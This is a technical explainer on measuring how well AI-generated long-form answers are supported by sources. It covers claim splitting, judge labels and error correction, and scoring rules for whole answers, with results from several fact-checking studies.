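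Evaluations commonly discard vague text. *Nomad* (2026), which evaluates research reports, instructs the model not to extract opinions, general statements or vague assertions. *NewsBench* (2026) deliberately extracts too many claims, then keeps only those specific enough to verify independently. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) lets the model omit vague text and excludes statements whose ambiguity the overview does not resolve. It asks the model for an explanation if an overview yields no claims, but not if the model extracts one claim and discards the rest.

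Amatya and colleagues give a response without any claims a precision of zero. Adding one supported claim to such a response would raise its precision to 100 percent, even if the rest remained vague.

Evaluators have good reason to discard text that a judge can't check, since any verdict on it would be arbitrary. They can still report how much of the answer they discarded, which would distinguish a short factual answer from a long vague one. Leaving out checkable content is harder to justify. If the omitted content fails as often as the rest, the failure rate stays about right. But if a method tends to skip looser, more interpretive sentences, and those have less support, the answer will look better supported than it is.

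### How finely to cut

Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson divide the claim that California and New York banned plastic bags by state, then show that the splitting could continue down to "California exists". Splitting too finely also produces redundant claims. SAFE extracted four claims from one sentence about Longwood House: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the praise had no support, the first two claims would still pass.

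Coarse claims have the opposite problem, in that a single error can make a larger share of them fail. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a passage that places France in Europe and states its population in 2026, excluding overseas departments. VERISCORE splits this into two claims, while RefChecker, which writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, splits it into four. If only the year were wrong, half of VERISCORE's claims would fail but only a quarter of RefChecker's.

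TriQua keeps the population claim together for the search and the verdict, but scores its parts separately. The judge marks which part is wrong, so an error in the year counts as one wrong unit and the population figure still gets credit. TriQua also counts repeated parts only once. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, its scores differed from human scores by an average of 8.2 percentage points with the largest Qwen model, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VERISCORE. The improvement is small, and the human scores were based on atomic facts, which may favour methods that count small units.

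Smaller claims can be easier to judge. In *CREDENCE* (2026), splitting compound claims improved fact-checking accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 0.2 percentage points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 on complex scientific claims. *CREDENCE* also warns that FActScore-style splitting often goes too far and weakens qualifications, such as who made a statement or how certain it is.

### ElementCheck

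*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where possible. It selects checkable sentences, works out what words such as "he" refer to, and lists the pairs of entities that each sentence explicitly links. These pairs, called elements, form a network. If every entity can be reached from every other in at most three links, a judge assesses the whole sentence at once. Otherwise, the judge assesses each pair separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence leaves a pair undecided, the method writes a fuller claim about it and searches again.

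On the same answers, SAFE checked an average of 94 units per answer, VERISCORE 34 and ElementCheck 17.5. Ten failures would be 11 percent of SAFE's units but 57 percent of ElementCheck's, although the number of failures would also depend on how the answers were split.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods on 5,020 sentences from 380 model responses and on two scientific benchmarks. Their main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported and unsupported sentences, multiplied by the share of sentences that received a verdict, which lowers the score of a method that skips sentences. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck scored 52.4, SAFE 51.6 and VERISCORE 47.4. With a large Qwen model, ElementCheck scored 65.9 and VERISCORE 54.1.

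Part of this lead comes from the scoring method. The test scores whole sentences, so other methods' claims had to be matched back to sentences, and any sentence without a match counted as skipped. On 2,468 sentences that ElementCheck, VERISCORE and a third method all covered, ElementCheck was no better than VERISCORE at separating supported from unsupported sentences (73.8 against 74.4 percent). It was better when contradicted sentences and sentences without evidence counted as separate classes (57.1 against 51.8 percent).

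The second search seems to account for much of the method's ability to catch unsupported sentences. In a version that sent every sentence through the element check, adding the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16 to 52 percent. Choosing which sentences needed the full procedure then cut the share of sentences sent for a second search from 59 to 21 percent, with no loss of balanced accuracy.

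ElementCheck fails a whole sentence if any one element is contradicted, so it loses the partial credit that FActScore was created to give. It also checks one sentence at a time, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it only partly covers factual problems that span several sentences.

### True statements in a misleading order

An answer can mislead even if every claim in it is supported. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, give the example of a story in which Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she then goes out with John. If an answer puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence. Each event still happened, so checking the claims separately doesn't reveal the problem.

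The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 sets of such texts, based on summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini broke each correct summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account one event at a time, as if they had happened in the shuffled order. At the easiest of four difficulty levels, 80 to 90 percent of the possible pairs of events are in the wrong order, and at the hardest only 5 to 15 percent are. Annotators who reviewed 200 of the accounts found that nearly all changed the meaning of the original summary while keeping its events intact.

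Evaluators then scored the correct and misleading texts against the original source. The results below show how often a correct text would score higher than a misleading one, where guessing would give 50 percent.

| Evaluator | What it judges | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Atomic facts | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.6% | 56.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | The whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
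| DoveScore | Facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

FActScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so the same model did much better when it read the whole text than when it judged separate facts. It was still far from reliable. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, and newer models may do better. A language model wrote all the misleading texts, so the results may not carry over to human writing.

Zheng and colleagues propose DoveScore to fix this. It separates events from descriptions, whose order does not matter, and checks both against the source. It then multiplies the share of events that are supported by the share of event pairs in the right order. The final score is the average of this product and the share of descriptions that are supported, weighted by the number of events and descriptions. Suppose a text has eight events and two descriptions, all supported. With 10 percent of the event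 pairs reversed, it would score 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92, and with 85 percent reversed it would score 0.32.

If every step worked perfectly, a correct summary would score 1 and every misleading version would score less. In practice, the method did only one point better than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, and slightly worse at the hardest level. The steps must therefore introduce many errors, and Zheng and colleagues say the sorting of events most needs work.

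### One name, several people

Restoring context to a claim can hide an error. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a generated biography that says Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a different Dick Hanley, who was in American football. After "he" is replaced with "Dick Hanley", each claim matches one of the two men's Wikipedia pages, so the biography gets a perfect FActScore.

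To see how often this happens, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models five retrieved passages for each name and asked for a biography. They also devised a stricter score, D-FActScore, which groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that fits it best. Annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models.

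| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |

Llama falls from second place to third. It tended to copy sentences from the passages, which kept the individual claims accurate but mixed up people who shared a name. ChatGPT more often wrote a separate biography for each person.

An automatic version of D-FActScore produced the same ranking but was more lenient. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 8.9 points, compared with 16.4 when annotators did the scoring. The method also relies on Wikipedia having a separate page for each person. On the open web, an evaluator would first have to work out which person each page is about.

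Missing context causes similar trouble when the name is not the main problem. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence about John Smith's remarks on electric vehicles, from which the claim that he supports government regulations is extracted. A search might find that he opposes regulation of healthcare and lead the judge to reject a claim that was accurate in context. They tested for this by adding the missing context to each claim and searching again. With every method, for about one claim in five, either the verdict changed or the evidence found for the short claim did not support the full one.

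### Conclusions that no source draws

An answer can also connect true facts incorrectly. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Splitting the sentence into two atomic facts leaves two true claims and drops the "because". D-FActScore does not address this loss.

Keeping a sentence whole preserves the link between its parts but makes the sentence harder to verify. *VERISCORE* discusses the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A source may confirm the victory and the reputation without saying that one strengthened the other. People checked 320 of the method's claims against search results and found nine contradicted. Another 128 were inconclusive because the results neither supported nor contradicted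 at least one part of the claim, and that part was sometimes the link.

Claimify would probably discard many such conclusions as interpretation. When a sentence says that Islamic calligraphy developed various styles, "reflecting the diversity and creativity of Islamic civilization", it keeps only the part about the styles. If a method treated the sentence about Harrison's confidence the same way, the twelve claims from Answer C would become ten, and only the one about Bombay would lack evidence. The failure rate would fall from 25 to 10 percent because the method had discarded the least supported sentence.

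A source can support a conclusion by directly implying it, as Harrison's dates imply his age when the album came out. It is harder to decide whether a source implies a causal link. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) proposes extracting the events in the claim and in the evidence, along with relations between them such as "causes" and "prevents". The evidence supports the claim if it connects the same or similar events by the same relation, and contradicts it if the relation is the opposite. Evidence that A causes B and B causes C can also support the claim that A causes C. The method can help only if the earlier split kept the cause and effect together in one claim.

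Another approach is to decide in advance which connections a good answer should contain. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) does this with separate checks for order and relationships. However, someone has to write the checks for each question, and they may not cover a connection the model invents.

Claims can also depend on one another without a word like "because" to link them. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that got a historical figure's profession wrong and then made up a whole life to match. When asked about the profession separately, the model gave inconsistent answers. In a list of claims, each invented detail counts as another failure, although they all follow from the first mistake. Min and colleagues labelled such dependent facts irrelevant but still counted them in the denominator. If the source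 doesn't cover most of the invented details, one contradicted claim at the start can leave most of the later claims without evidence.

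## Deciding whether a source supports, contradicts or is silent on a claim

After an evaluator splits an answer into claims, a judge, usually a model, compares each claim with the source set and labels it. Some judges use two labels (supported and not supported), while others use three (supported, contradicted and no evidence).

### Two labels or three

A two-way judge labels both the wrong release date in Answer A and the unsourced mention of Liverpool in Answer B "not supported". Counting the labels doesn't separate the two kinds of failure either, because an answer that got eight of the paragraph's facts wrong and two right would have the same 80 percent failure rate as Answer B.

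In ordinary text, most claims that fail outright seem to lack evidence rather than contradict it. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) reports verdicts on 77,272 claims from memos by four AI agents. Depending on the agent, 1.2 to 1.8 percent of the claims were refuted and 5.2 to 10.6 percent were unverified. Wrong numbers accounted for 61 percent of the refuted claims from Codex, 79 percent of those from Claude and 88 percent of those from DeepSeek, perhaps because a contradiction is clearest when the source and the claim both give a figure.

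A filter that removes every unsupported claim before a user sees the answer needs only two labels, supported and unsupported. An evaluator who wants to know what went wrong needs a third label, to separate claims the source contradicts from claims on which it is silent, and a judge that applies the labels properly. Saeed and Razniewski's judge prompt for their model-written encyclopedia includes a strict rule that silence never counts as refutation, with three worked examples. They warn that a judge without this rule confuses the two and inflates the share of false claims.

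### Half-supported claims and conflicting sources

Even three labels don't settle every case. A source may support half of a claim and not mention the rest, or two sources may disagree. Three judge prompts from 2026 handle these cases differently. One comes from ElementCheck, a method by Wang and colleagues that avoids splitting sentences where it can. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) uses a two-way prompt to compare a cheap judge, an expensive one and a cascade of both. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels and gives every judge the same fixed evidence.

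| Claim and evidence | ElementCheck | Cascade study | Fixed-evidence study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison studied the sitar with Ravi Shankar. The source does not mention it. | Not enough evidence | Not supported | Not enough information |
| Harrison was the Beatles' lead guitarist and came from Liverpool. The source confirms only the first part. | Not enough evidence | Not supported | Not enough information |
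| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*, released in 1970. The source confirms the title but dates it to 1968. | Refuted | Not supported | Refuted |
| *Wonderwall Music* came out in 1968. One source agrees and another gives 1970. | Not enough evidence | No explicit rule | Conflicting evidence |

ElementCheck's "not enough evidence" label covers silence, partial support and conflict between sources. When ElementCheck checks pairs of entities one at a time, its judge has a separate label for conflicting evidence, but the method merges that label with "not enough evidence" before scoring.

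How the prompt treats half-supported claims can change the results more than anything else in it. The investment study labels them separately as "partially verified", which applied to 27 percent of Codex's claims and 42 percent of Claude's. If the study had counted them as lacking evidence, Claude's rate for that label would have risen from 11 to 53 percent. Splitting claims more finely would remove some of these cases.

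It can also be unclear whether a source contradicts a claim or describes something else. One claim in the fixed-evidence study was that tourism makes up 24 percent of Kenya's GDP, while the evidence gave figures of 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent. Three of the four judges returned "refuted", matching the reference label. A stricter procedure in the same study returned no verdict, because the claim did not give a year and the procedure's rules barred comparisons across unstated periods. The stricter reading is logically easier to defend, but it would leave many obviously wrong statistics without a verdict.

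### The "undecidable" label in FactBench

Even complete evidence does not settle every claim. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a claim that the difference in memory bandwidth between two graphics cards is "relatively small". Published specifications give both bandwidths, but the verdict depends on what counts as small. The paper's evaluation method labels a claim "undecidable" if it is ambiguous or partly correct, or if a web search does not settle it. It labels a claim "unsupported" only if the evidence shows the claim to be wrong, which is narrower than the usual meaning.

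FactBench consists of 1,000 prompts from real conversations with chatbots, chosen because they tended to produce incorrect or undecidable claims. Llama 3.1 405B was no more precise than the much smaller Llama 3.1 70B, and sometimes less. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's more subjective answers, which contained more undecidable claims. With only two labels, the larger model would have seemed simply to get more facts wrong.

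The hallucination score used to choose the prompts partly merges the unsupported and undecidable labels again. It adds the number of unsupported claims to half the number of undecidable ones, then divides by the square root of the number of checkable claims. If all eight unsourced claims in Answer B count as undecidable, the answer scores 4/√10, or about 1.26. An answer with four false claims and six supported ones gets the same score.

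### Entailment models, small checkers and prompted models

An entailment model is a classifier that reads a passage and a claim, then estimates whether the passage implies the claim, contradicts it or does neither. These outcomes correspond to the labels "supports", "contradicts" and "is silent". The model doesn't explain its label, and it is usually small enough to run with little compute.

*An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares an entailment model with three language models (Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) on scientific claims. When the entailment model and a language model disagreed, the language model was right in 76 to 78 percent of cases and the entailment model in 12 to 14 percent. In most of these disagreements, the language model's label was "not enough evidence" and the entailment model's was support or contradiction.

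Combining the two by recording every disagreement as "not enough evidence" corrected 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts but overrode 133 of its right ones. The share of claims without enough evidence was 50.4 percent in the reference labels, 63.9 percent for Qwen3 alone and 71.8 percent for the combination. The rule is meant to be cautious, but it would make answers look less well sourced than they are.

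Small trained checkers are a second option. The best known is MiniCheck, which Tang, Laban and Durrett introduced in 2024. It decides only whether a document supports a claim, so it cannot distinguish contradiction from silence. Do Rosario and Atef credit it with showing that specialised checkers can perform nearly as well as much larger judges. They tested one version of MiniCheck but excluded it because it scored far below the other judges and they could not tell whether the model or their adaptation was at fault.

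VeriFastScore, another trained checker, uses a small Llama model to extract and verify all the claims in an answer in roughly one pass. In Wang and colleagues' tests, its balanced accuracy averaged 58.4 percent, compared with 53.5 percent for SAFE and 64.8 percent for ElementCheck, both using GPT-4o-mini.

The third option is to prompt a general-purpose language model. Changing the labels then requires only a new prompt, whereas a trained checker would need new training data. Prompted models cost more per claim, and their verdicts depend on how the prompt defines sufficient evidence.

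### What accuracy figures hide

Do Rosario and Atef compared GPT-6 Astra, a large language model, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a label and a probability but no text. They used 495 human-labelled claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark. Their cascade keeps Jev's label if its probability is high enough and otherwise uses Astra's.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed as supported | Cost per 1,000 claims |
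|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | $8.93 |
| Cascade | 74.1% | 19.2% | $2.92 |

The judges' balanced accuracy scores are too close to rank them. However, Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims and Astra accepted 28, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra also rejected more supported claims than Jev did, which offset this advantage in balanced accuracy. A developer who wants to stop unsupported claims from reaching users would still have good reason to pay for Astra.

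The cascade cost about a third as much as Astra alone. But sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked about as well, so the saving came from using Astra less often rather than from sending it the harder claims.

Pavlíček and colleagues tested four open models on 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims investigated by professional fact-checkers. For each claim, the models received the evidence that annotators had recorded, mixed with passages about other claims. The table shows how many verdicts matched the reference label.

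| Judge | Supported (105) | Refuted (105) | Not enough information (45) | Conflicting (45) | All (300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 72 | 74 | 33 | 7 | 186 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 44 | 73 | 38 | 1 | 156 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 76 | 36 | 1 | 157 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 19 | 38 | 42 | 0 | 99 |

The smallest model did best. The 27B Qwen model took almost three times as long per claim (123 seconds against 46) and answered "not enough information" for 59 of the 105 supported claims. One claim named two men who had received eight-month sentences for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentences but did not name the men. The 9B model labelled the claim as supported, which matched the reference label. The 27B model did not, on the grounds that nothing linked the named men to the event.

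The larger model arguably followed the prompt more closely, since the prompt required evidence for the whole claim. The researchers also developed the prompt with the 9B model and ran every model in compressed form with reasoning switched off. The result is therefore poor evidence that small models judge better in general, but it shows that a stricter reading of the same instructions can lead a model to label dozens of supported claims as lacking evidence.

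The 9B model's score rose from 186 to 196 when the study ran it five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and took the majority verdict. This used about five times as many tokens. The study also tested a "Tribunal", in which two roles quote evidence for or against the claim and an auditor decides what each quotation shows. With the 9B model in every role, the Tribunal alone matched only 164 reference labels because it often gave no definite verdict. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it was definite and the 9B judge's verdict elsewhere gave a score of 195, with about as many tokens as the majority vote.

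Scores also depend on the number of labels. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy on Wang and colleagues' 5,020 sentences was 71.3 percent with two labels and 53.6 percent with three. Guessing would score 50 percent with two labels and 33 percent with three, so part of the drop comes simply from adding a label. The full procedure took about 26 model calls and 25,000 tokens per answer.

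Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, report accuracy of up to 97 percent with three labels on 3,396 claims about New York court decisions. A model wrote the claims from the decisions, often by changing one detail of a supported claim, and the judges that labeled each claim had the full text of the decision. This task is much easier than checking a real answer against search results.

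### Which labels judges confuse

Judges most often confuse "supported" with "no evidence". In Demir and Canbaz's tests, judges were worse at detecting missing support than contradiction. Their performance dropped most on claims that cited a plausible precedent that did not appear in the decision.

Two other studies published full counts of which labels their judges confused. *VISTA* (2025) compares GPT-5's verdicts with a human consensus on claims from conversations. *MiniVer-V* (2026) covers claims about short videos. The counts below are for its baseline, which used all the available evidence.

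| Human label | Judged supported | Judged contradicted | Judged no evidence | Other label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations: contradicted (8) | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Conversations: no evidence (213) | 41 | 11 | 140 | 21 |
| Videos: contradicted (39) | 9 | 24 | 6 | – |
| Videos: no evidence (59) | 33 | 11 | 15 | – |

In both studies, judges mistook claims without evidence for supported claims more often than for contradicted ones. The video judge labelled more than half of the claims that lacked evidence as supported. This error makes a largely unsupported answer look better than it is. The opposite error is also common. For example, the 27B Qwen model answered "not enough information" for 59 supported claims. Whether a judge overstates or understates how much evidence is missing depends on the model and the prompt.

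Confusion between "contradicted" and "no evidence" is rarer, but it does more harm when few claims are really contradicted. Excluding claims that people had verified, GPT-5 labelled 20 claims in the conversations as contradicted, but people agreed on only six. Most of the other 14 had no evidence either way. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 would report at least two and a half times as many contradicted claims as people found.

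These errors can also change how a whole answer is classified. GPT-5 labelled about 5 percent of the claims without evidence as contradicted. If each of the eight such claims in Answer B independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one false contradiction would be 35 percent. A single false contradiction would stop Answer B from counting as largely unsupported, because the working definition allows no contradicted claims.

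Contradictions are also easy to miss when the judge relies on web searches. ElementCheck correctly labelled only about 25 percent of the contradicted sentences, with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.1 as the judge. For sentences without evidence, it was correct on 48 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 81 percent with GPT-5.1. It probably missed contradictions partly because the search results often did not include the contradicting source.

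Pavlíček and colleagues tested the boundary more directly by removing the annotated evidence and leaving only passages about other claims, so that "not enough information" should usually be the right answer. The 9B Qwen model still gave a definite verdict on 43 of the 300 claims, and the 27B model on 21. Most of these verdicts matched the reference labels, which suggests that the models had memorized the facts or that some passages were relevant after all. But the Tribunal labelled the claim that a year of veganism saves 365 animals as refuted, based on a passage about a prank website called React 365.

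There is less evidence on how often people disagree about this boundary. Two annotators judged each of 4,467 claims for FactBench, so their labels could be compared directly. *VISTA* compares its judges with a consensus, which hides any earlier disagreement. The bacon case suggests that people and models can read the evidence in the same way and still differ over how much of a claim it has to cover.

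### Correcting the measured share for judge errors

A judge's mistakes do not cancel out unless its false alarms happen to equal its misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires two rates, which the evaluator estimates from a sample of claims that people have labelled:

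- *s* is the share of unsupported claims that the judge correctly flags.
- *f* is the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags.

If *u* is the true share of unsupported claims, the judge will on average report a share *r*, where

> *r* = *s* × *u* + *f* × (1 − *u*)

Solving for *u* gives the correction, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out in slightly different notation:

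> *u* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Do Rosario and Atef's results imply that GPT-6 Astra flagged 170 of the 198 unsupported claims, so *s* is 0.859, and 79 of the 297 supported ones, so *f* is 0.266. Suppose Astra now judges a new set of 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. It would flag about 86 of those 100, along with 239 of the 900 supported claims. The measured share would be 32.5 percent, more than three times the true one. The correction recovers the right figure:

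> *u* = (0.325 − 0.266) / (0.859 − 0.266) ≈ 0.10

Jev would report 24 percent for the same claims because it raises fewer false alarms. If 80 percent of the claims were unsupported, both judges would underestimate the rate, with Astra reporting 74 percent and Jev 65 percent. Uncorrected scores therefore make good and bad answers look more alike than they are, and two judges with almost equal balanced accuracy can report quite different rates.

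The correction makes the estimate less precise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate's variance grows with 1/(*s* − *f*)². With Astra's rates, the margin of error would be about 1.7 times as wide, even before allowing for uncertainty in *s* and *f*. The paper also warns against using one labelled sample to correct the scores of two different models. If the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's, the corrected scores can rank the models in the wrong order.

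The formula cannot correct for missed failures if the judge reports none, because a measured share of zero gives a corrected estimate that is zero or negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which an automated judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

An evaluator can apply the same formula to contradicted claims alone by merging the other labels into one, but it is difficult to find enough contradicted claims to estimate *s*. Only eight of the 888 claims in *VISTA* were contradicted, so changing one verdict would shift the estimate by 12.5 percentage points. Evaluators could add deliberately written false claims to the sample, but Demir and Canbaz's high scores suggest that judges may catch these more easily than the errors in real answers.

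## Turning claim verdicts into a score for the whole answer

After a judge has labelled the claims, an evaluator has to combine the verdicts into a score. One option is to pool the claims from all the answers and report the share that fail. Another is to pass or fail each answer by a rule and report the share of answers that fail. Two models with the same share of failing claims can differ greatly in how many of their answers fail, and two reasonable pass/fail rules can rank them in opposite orders.

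### Four scoring rules

Suppose a model writes *N* answers, and answer *i* contains *n*ᵢ claims, of which *k*ᵢ fail. Here a claim fails if it is unsupported, but the same formulas work if only contradicted claims, or only claims without evidence, count as failures.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled claim-level rate | Σ*k*ᵢ / Σ*n*ᵢ | Share of all claims that fail |
| Average per-answer rate | (1/*N*) × Σ(*k*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) | Mean of the answers' own failure rates |
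| Any-failure rate | (number of answers with *k*ᵢ ≥ 1) / *N* | Share of answers with at least one failing claim |
| Threshold rate | (number of answers with *k*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ > *t*) / *N* | Share of answers in which more than a set share *t* of the claims fail |

The any-failure rule is the threshold rule with *t* set to zero. Annotators applying the AIS standard use it when they reject an output for a single unsupported span. FActScore instead calculates the share of supported facts in each answer and averages those shares across answers.

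In Answer A, about George Harrison, one claim in ten fails, and in Answer B eight in ten do. With the threshold at one half, the four rules give these results:

| Score | Answer A | Answer B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled claim-level rate | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 45% |
| Average per-answer rate | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| Any-failure rate | Fails | Fails | 100% |
| Threshold rate | Passes | Fails | 50% |

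The threshold rule is the only one of the two pass-or-fail rules that separates the answers. To find answers that are largely unsupported under the working definition, an evaluator has to apply the rule only to claims without evidence and exclude answers with contradictions.

Pooling and averaging agree here only because both answers have ten claims. Suppose a model writes a 40-claim report with two failures and a two-claim reply in which both claims fail. The pooled rate is 4 out of 42, or 9.5 percent, while the average of the two answers' rates is 52.5 percent. Pooling weights each claim equally, so long answers dominate, while averaging weights each answer equally, so the reply's two claims together count as much as the report's 40.

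### Two models with the same claim-level rate

Suppose two models each write 100 answers of ten claims. One makes a single unsupported claim in every answer, while the other writes 90 fully supported answers and ten in which every claim is unsupported. Both models have 100 unsupported claims out of 1,000.

| Score | One failure in every answer | Ten answers fail completely |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled claim-level rate | 10% | 10% |
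| Average per-answer rate | 10% | 10% |
| Any-failure rate | 100% | 10% |
| Threshold rate (*t* = one half) | 0% | 10% |

The any-failure rule ranks the second model higher, since it has only ten bad answers, and the threshold rule ranks the first model higher. Both rankings are valid, but they suit different readers. A lawyer who can't file a document with even one unsupported statement would have to correct all 100 of the first model's answers but only ten of the second's. Someone who reads for the general picture would get it from every one of the first model's answers, but ten of the second's would badly mislead them, or at least leave them without sources.

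In this example, any threshold from 10 percent to just below 100 gives the same result, because no answer has a failure rate in between. Real answers do have failure rates in that range, so moving the threshold from 50 to 40 percent could change the score. An evaluator can avoid depending on one threshold by publishing the number of failing claims in each answer, so that readers can calculate all four scores.

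Concentrated failures also make the claim-level rate less certain. If all 1,000 claims were independent, a rate of 10 percent would have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. In the model with ten bad answers, though, the claims in each answer either all pass or all fail, so the 1,000 claims carry no more information than 100 yes-or-no results, and the margin is about 6 points. An evaluator can estimate the margin properly by resampling whole answers instead of single claims.

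### What to expect if failures are independent

The two models are the extreme cases. If every answer has *n* claims and the claim-level failure rate is *p*, the any-failure rate is lowest, at *p*, when the failed claims fill whole answers. It is highest, at *n* × *p*, when no answer has more than one failed claim, and it can't exceed 100 percent.

A useful reference point between these limits is the rate that would result if each claim failed independently of the others. The chance that one claim passes is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The remaining answers have at least one failure:

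> any-failure rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For ten-claim answers with a claim-level rate of 10 percent, this comes to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The rate climbs quickly with the number of claims:

| Claim-level rate | 5 claims | 10 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 92.3% |
| 10% | 41.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% |

If claims failed independently, answers would almost never be largely unsupported. With ten claims and a 10 percent failure rate, more than half the claims would fail in only about one answer in 6,800. If a model produces such answers more often than that, something is making its claims fail together.

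An any-failure rate below the one expected if claims failed independently therefore suggests that failures cluster in some answers. Likely reasons include that some questions are harder than others and that claims in one answer often depend on the same search or page. An early mistake can also lead a model to invent further details that fit it. A rate above the independent one would suggest that failures are spread unusually evenly, as they might be if a model ended every answer with an unsourced claim.

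However, differences in the number of claims per answer can look like clustered failures. Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews found that overviews averaged about three claims and that 67 percent of claims were supported. If every overview had exactly three claims and failures were independent, 30 percent of overviews would be fully supported, but at least 39 percent were. If half the overviews had one claim and half had five, the average would still be three, and independent failures would leave 40 percent fully supported. These averages alone therefore aren't enough to determine whether failures cluster. An evaluator with the full data can avoid this problem by applying the formula to each answer's own number of claims and averaging the results.

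### Clustering in SourceCheckup

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models on 800 medical questions. It uses SourceCheckup, an automated pipeline that checks whether the sources a model cites support its statements. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

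If statements failed independently, that combination would occur only if responses had about two statements each, since 1 − 0.7² is 51 percent. The responses were probably longer, because the study covers 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, or about ten per response, and a two-statement response would need five sources to yield ten pairs.

*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports the averages needed for a fuller check. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions from pages on the Mayo Clinic website, the physicians' reference UpToDate and the Reddit forum r/AskDocs. Five models answered the questions and listed their sources. GPT-4 then split each response into statements and compared every statement with each of that response's sources. A statement counted as supported if at least one source backed it, and a response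 counted as supported only if all its statements were supported. The statement-level rate is therefore pooled, and the response-level rate uses the any-failure rule.

The column of expected rates below is not from the paper. It comes from putting the paper's averages into the formula for independent failures.

| Model | Statements per response | Unsupported statements | Responses with a failure, expected | Responses with a failure, observed |
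|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with search | 6.18 | 30.6% | 89.5% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4 | 4.22 | 57.8% | 97.4% | 77.3% |
| Claude 2.1 | 3.84 | 74.8% | 99.5% | 86.3% |
| Mistral Medium | 3.29 | 78.1% | 99.3% | 87.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.58 | 85.7% | 99.3% | 92.4% |

All five models had fewer failing responses than they would if statements failed independently, and the gap was largest for GPT-4 with search. Differences in response length are unlikely to explain a gap that large, because they would have to be extreme. For example, 78 percent of responses might contain a single statement and the rest about 25 each.

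Much of the clustering comes from responses that cite no sources. GPT-4 with search gave none in over 20 percent of its responses, even though the prompt asked for them, which left every statement in those responses unsupported. If the share was exactly 20 percent and these responses were of average length, they would account for about two thirds of the unsupported statements. Among the other responses, about 13 percent of statements would be unsupported, and 32 percent of responses would contain at least one. Some clustering would therefore remain, since independent failures at that rate would affect 59 percent of responses.

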